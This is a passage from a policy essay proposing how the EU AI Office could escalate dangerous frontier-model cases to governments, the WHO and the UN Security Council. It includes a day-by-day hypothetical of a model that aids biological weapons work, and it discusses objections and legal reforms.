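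The IAEA began with a narrow task. According to Carlson's history of the agency's rules, in 1961 they covered materials and equipment it had supplied. The standard agreement covering all of a state's nuclear material followed in 1972, after the NPT. An AI inspectorate that began limited checks in 2027 and developed at the same pace would have a comparably broad agreement in 2038.

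## Designing the handover for AI

Finance, accident notification and nuclear safeguards each offer something that an escalation pathway for AI would need, but none would work for AI unchanged.

| | Finance | Accident notification | Safeguards referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Act or explain inside the EU; FSB practices are voluntary | Binding on the treaty's parties, with no penalty | The IAEA's board must report a breach it has found; the Security Council may impose sanctions |
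| Speed | No fixed time for an emergency warning; the FSB and IMF brief ministers twice a year | "Forthwith" | From the same day to 454 days after the finding |
| Access to evidence | Data that supervisors already collect | The responsible government's account, checked against other countries' radiation readings | Inspectors on site, unless the state keeps them out |
| Regional body's standing | The ESRB issues its own warnings; the Commission and the ECB are FSB members | Euratom is a party in its own right | Euratom and ABACC inspect, but cannot refer a case |

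The pathway below combines the duty to act or explain from finance with the short early message from the 1986 accident convention. Under nuclear rules, a refusal to admit inspectors can itself justify a referral, but applying that rule to AI would need a treaty.

### A possible pathway

The following pathway combines these parts with recent proposals on AI crises. No government has adopted it, and its deadlines are suggestions.

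*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by someone with five years' experience of emergency humanitarian response, treats deciding when to escalate as more an institutional problem than a technical one. In the EU, who decides could depend on what the AI Office wants from the recipient. A senior official at the Office could send a notification on their own authority. The Commission would decide on a referral, after hearing the AI Board and the scientific panel, because a referral commits the EU to a public position against a company and perhaps its government. For the gravest triggers, such as an AI system giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, notification would be the default, and officials would need permission only to withhold it. If the scientific panel asked for an escalation, the Commission would have a week to do so or explain why not.

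The file should be short enough for a minister to read and have four parts:

- The evidence: which model the evaluators tested, how, with what result, and whether anyone has repeated the test.
- The confidence: how likely the Office thinks the harm is, and what would change its mind.
- The measures tried: what the Office asked of the developer, the reply, and any powers it has not used, with the reason.
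- The action requested: one specific request with a date.

The confidence part will be the hardest to write. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are. One approach they review places a risk in a broad band and records the assumptions and uncertainty behind the estimate. The Office could do the same, since a recipient can challenge a written assumption more easily than a bare percentage. It should also prepare an open summary of the file and a confidential annex for recipients that have agreed to protect it.

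The file should go to whoever can reduce the harm soonest, usually the developer's home government for the model itself and a sector body for the people at risk. Cases that fit no sector need a default recipient. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) suggest that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which they note an institution can adopt without waiting for a treaty. The World Internet Conference report, drafted mainly at Chinese institutions, also names ODET as a base for a UN platform on AI safety. Agreement between two such different groups is encouraging. But ODET is part of the UN Secretariat and cannot give orders to governments or companies, so it could receive a case and find someone to handle it but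 not resolve it alone.

A recipient would acknowledge any message within 24 hours. After a referral, it would have seven days to accept or decline the case, and 30 days to act or explain why it had not. Continuing harms, such as a steady flow of deepfakes, could have longer deadlines. The AI Office would keep responsibility until the recipient accepted in writing. The recipient would then make the decision the Office had requested, while the Office would still supervise the EU market and report any change in the model or the evidence.

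If the recipient declined a case, it would have to give a reason, and the reason would determine what happened next. A case outside the recipient's mandate would go to the next suitable body, or to the default recipient. If the evidence was too weak, the Office would test again and resubmit. If governments were deadlocked, the Commission would turn to those willing to act without the others. Silence past the deadline would count as a refusal, so that a case could not disappear. The Office could resubmit a case to the same body only with new evidence. Otherwise, the two might send it back and forth for months.

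### A biological weapons case, day by day

The example is again a model that materially helps people with ordinary laboratory training work towards a biological weapon, though nobody is known to have misused it. A foreign company sells it in the EU and runs it on servers in its home state, which is a permanent member of the Security Council. The company disputes the AI Office's test result and refuses to restrict the model. Under present rules, and with officials working unusually quickly, events might run as follows.

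| Day | Notification | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | Evaluators report the result; the Office gives the company 48 hours to restrict the model | – |
| 1 | The Office sends a summary to the home government, the WHO and the UN Secretary-General | – |
| 2 | The company refuses, and the Office informs the recipients | The Commission asks outside experts to repeat the test |
| 4 | The WHO asks to see the evidence; the home government has not replied | The experts confirm the result; the Commission bars the model from the EU market and decides to refer the case |
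| 7 | The Commission's lawyers are still considering the WHO's request | The Commission looks for an EU government to sponsor the case |
| 9 | – | The sponsor writes to the president of the Security Council |
| 11 | – | The Council meets |
| 14 | – | The home state vetoes a resolution asking it to restrict the model |
| 28 | – | Last day for the General Assembly to debate the veto |

The timetable is optimistic about how quickly the Commission would act. In 2026, the Commission took until late November to obtain answers about an attack in July. Its ban might also be delayed if the company went to court.

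The notification leaves Brussels within a day, but no recipient has a duty to answer it, and it stalls when they ask how good the evidence is. WHO officials would want to know this before they told countries to prepare for an unusual outbreak. Their work normally starts with an outbreak to verify, but here they have none, and the AI Act's confidentiality rule does not clearly allow the Commission to show them the test results.

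The referral stalls in two places. From day 4 to day 9, the Commission has a decision but no sponsor to put it to the Council. On day 14, the veto rules out a binding order. The General Assembly could still recommend restrictions, but on day 28 the model would be online everywhere except the EU.

With the pathway in place, the WHO could read the confidential annex on day 1 and start advising health services that week. EU governments could agree in advance which of them would sponsor an urgent case, so they could send the letter to the Council on day 4. The case might then reach the Council on day 6 or 7, but the home state could still veto a resolution. Most of the benefit would therefore come from preparing earlier for an attack rather than from controlling the model.

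*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), lists 65 actions a government might need to take in an AI crisis and rates 13 of them against four kinds of scenario: biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. Existing institutions could handle part of the response to biological and cyber threats without special preparation. Actions that depended on companies' AI infrastructure were less available at short notice. The results are tentative because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and rated each action at most twice. The findings still match the case above, in which health services already exist but no authority outside the home state can switch off the model.

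After a veto, the Commission could ask the governments of other large markets to bar the model on the same day. The World Internet Conference report proposes protocols under which several countries would quickly suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze its funding. A group of willing governments could adopt such protocols without the company's home state. Lost sales might change the company's mind, but until then attackers could still use the model from outside the group.

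### Objections to escalation

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. A leak could expose a company's trade secrets or reveal to an attacker which model to use. The Office can leave out its test questions and answers, but even the model's name is dangerous while the model is online. The open summary should therefore withhold the name until the company has cut off access, and only recipients who can act on the name should receive it. To protect trade secrets, The Future Society, drawing on a meeting of 36 experts, recommends that trusted intermediaries collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymised or combined form. Cybersecurity already has such intermediaries, and the Trump administration's AI plan supports the idea for AI. Anonymised reports are useful for learning from past incidents, but the recipient of a referral has to know which company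 is involved.

A referral can still achieve something when the developer's home state is a permanent member of the Security Council, because a General Assembly debate and market bans remain possible after a veto. But no UN procedure can force a permanent member to have the model taken offline, which is the outcome that matters most in the biological case.

Diplomacy may also be too slow. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* accepts that UN processes move slowly, even though it regrets that Sam Altman of OpenAI left the UN out of the American-led forum he proposed in July 2026. The Chatham House paper also expects open-ended multilateral talks to be of little use in an emergency. It recommends doing the slow work beforehand and reserving private channels between decision-makers for the crisis itself. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down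 refrigerant gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft had been ready for years, so governments could move fairly quickly once they had the political will. But the draft did not create that will, and governments facing a dangerous AI model might not have years to wait for it.

Regional officials could use escalation to avoid hard decisions. An official who wants to avoid a fight with a large company could call the problem global and send it to the United Nations. The pathway limits this by leaving responsibility with the Office and requiring it to list the powers it has not used. A recipient could return a file if the Office had a remedy available and no good reason for not trying it. This test should apply only to referrals, because early notifications are valuable when they come before the sender has tried everything.

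Governments outside Europe may suspect the EU of exporting its rules. The EU has the most developed AI law of any region, so it would probably send most of the early cases, and the UN could end up assessing American and Chinese models by European standards. The World Internet Conference report cites a UN count of which states had joined seven recent international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The report criticizes rich countries for setting standards early and raising the cost of compliance for everyone else. Some of The Future Society's experts doubted that a single global standard was achievable, because countries differ in how much risk they accept and what their institutions can do.

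The best answer is to base a referral on a danger the recipient already recognises under its own rules. In the biological case, the Commission would cite the widely accepted ban on biological weapons rather than ask the Council to enforce the AI Act, and the Council would judge the danger for itself. The same route should be open to the African Union, ASEAN and states without a strong regional body. Even so, countries that cannot test models would depend on others' findings, so the objection would still partly hold until they had access to evaluators they trusted.

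If the Office often raised false alarms, recipients would learn to ignore it. A good trigger makes false alarms less frequent, and the Office could also ask first for steps that do little harm if the warning proves wrong, such as checking vaccine stocks. Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, including one that counts only measures that help without causing serious side effects. If larger studies confirm this, governments could begin to cooperate before they agree on how likely the danger is. The Office should also withdraw mistaken warnings promptly and publish how many of its past warnings proved correct, so that recipients can judge new warnings by its record.

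The last objection comes from the companies' side. If a report to Brussels can end up before the Security Council, a developer may look less hard for incidents or describe them vaguely. The Future Society's experts saw no perfect solution. They thought harsh penalties discourage disclosure, compulsory reporting can produce poor reports written only to satisfy the rules, and voluntary reporting misses serious harm. Their recommendations include compulsory reports for severe incidents, voluntary channels for near misses, and protection from competition law for companies that share safety information with each other.

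*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice already does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation investigators work on a similar no-blame principle. The AI Office could extend this principle to escalation by promising that a company's own prompt report would lead at first only to a notification. It would reserve referral for companies that hid an incident or refused to reduce the danger. A company that reported honestly would then have less to fear than one that stayed silent, provided that the Office could detect unreported incidents often enough to make the threat of referral credible, which at present it often can't.

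### Steps that could begin now

The easiest improvement is a list of people to call. Just Security attributes the uneven response to sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok to missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. Each country acted under its own law and on its own timetable, while users elsewhere could go on making the images. The site mentions the 24/7 network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only the convention's parties can use it, and only for police cooperation. The AI Office could name a duty officer now and ask ODET, the WHO and the main AI safety institutes to do the same. Gomez and Machado would also include institutions that track foreign influence campaigns on the list.

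Confidentiality agreements will take longer. The Commission can already make them with foreign regulators, but an agreement with a UN agency would probably need the member states' approval, as the EU's memorandum with ICAO did. The Commission should therefore start with the WHO and ODET, the agencies it would need first in the biological case.

Joint exercises would show whether these arrangements work. The Future Society warns that many organisations have never tested their response plans, and that staff may have forgotten their training or learned procedures that are now out of date. A half-day exercise on the biological case would show whether the WHO's duty officer could open the Commission's encrypted file. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, includes among its indicators participation since 2024 in multinational exercises with AI scenarios.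 Governments could use it to find experienced partners and to see which countries have been left out.

The choice of scenarios matters too. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a major American planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials thought they needed. Britain had ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk for years, but its plans did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and use every combination, which gives eight scenarios for each type of threat. The AI Office could run two a year, beginning with the harder ones, in which the developer refuses to cooperate.

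Regional bodies would need only the consent of the UN's scientific panel on AI to start sending it requests. The panel could publish a form for requesting a short brief about a risk, and promise to acknowledge each request within a few days and explain any refusal. It would still choose its own subjects, as its members would rightly insist.

The Chatham House paper also recommends cross-border teams of technical experts to help diagnose incidents as they unfold. It would base them in the existing international network of AI safety institutes, starting among allies that already share intelligence. This is realistic but could exclude China and most of the Global South. The institutes might also hesitate to take part, since several depend on companies for voluntary access to models before release. The Future Society warns that enforcement powers would damage those relationships. The teams should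 therefore advise on the evidence and leave referral decisions to bodies such as the Commission.

### Steps that need new law or a treaty

Two amendments to the AI Act would remove the worst delays on the European side. One would add international organisations to the bodies that may receive confidential files under an agreement. The other would require the Commission to notify bodies outside the EU when a model met one of the most serious triggers. Without that duty, officials under political pressure could keep finding reasons to delay.

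National laws would have to improve the flow of information from developers outside Europe. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, explaining why the model does not endanger national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. In the biological case, the developer would have to report a test that showed its safeguards failing, even if nobody had been harmed. The home government would then hear from its own company as well as from Brussels, and could less easily dismiss the warning as European interference. A company might make only modest claims so that few events could contradict them, so the agency would need the power to reject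 a case whose claims were too weak.

A General Assembly resolution could let regional organisations submit warnings in their own name and could ask UN bodies to acknowledge them. It would take a treaty to oblige a government to answer a warning about a developer on its territory, admit outside evaluators or restrict a model that failed their tests.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* is one proposal for such a treaty. It argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from misused or uncontrolled AI unless they cooperate, and that a few people in a handful of companies now make choices affecting everyone. A framework convention usually sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements. States that disagree about most AI issues could therefore begin by promising to name a contact point and answer one another's warnings, then add inspections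 later if trust grew. The danger is that they would agree to the general duties and never negotiate the details.

Chatham House's advice on ready-made agreements could reduce that danger. Governments would settle the core obligations and the wording in a calm period, and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and funding, until they were ready to bring the treaty into force. They would write it in modules so they could use the part that fit the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. A module on biological weapons would be the easiest to draft first because nearly every state has already promised to prevent such weapons on its territory. Negotiators would only have to agree on what that promise requires of a government whose companies build AI models.
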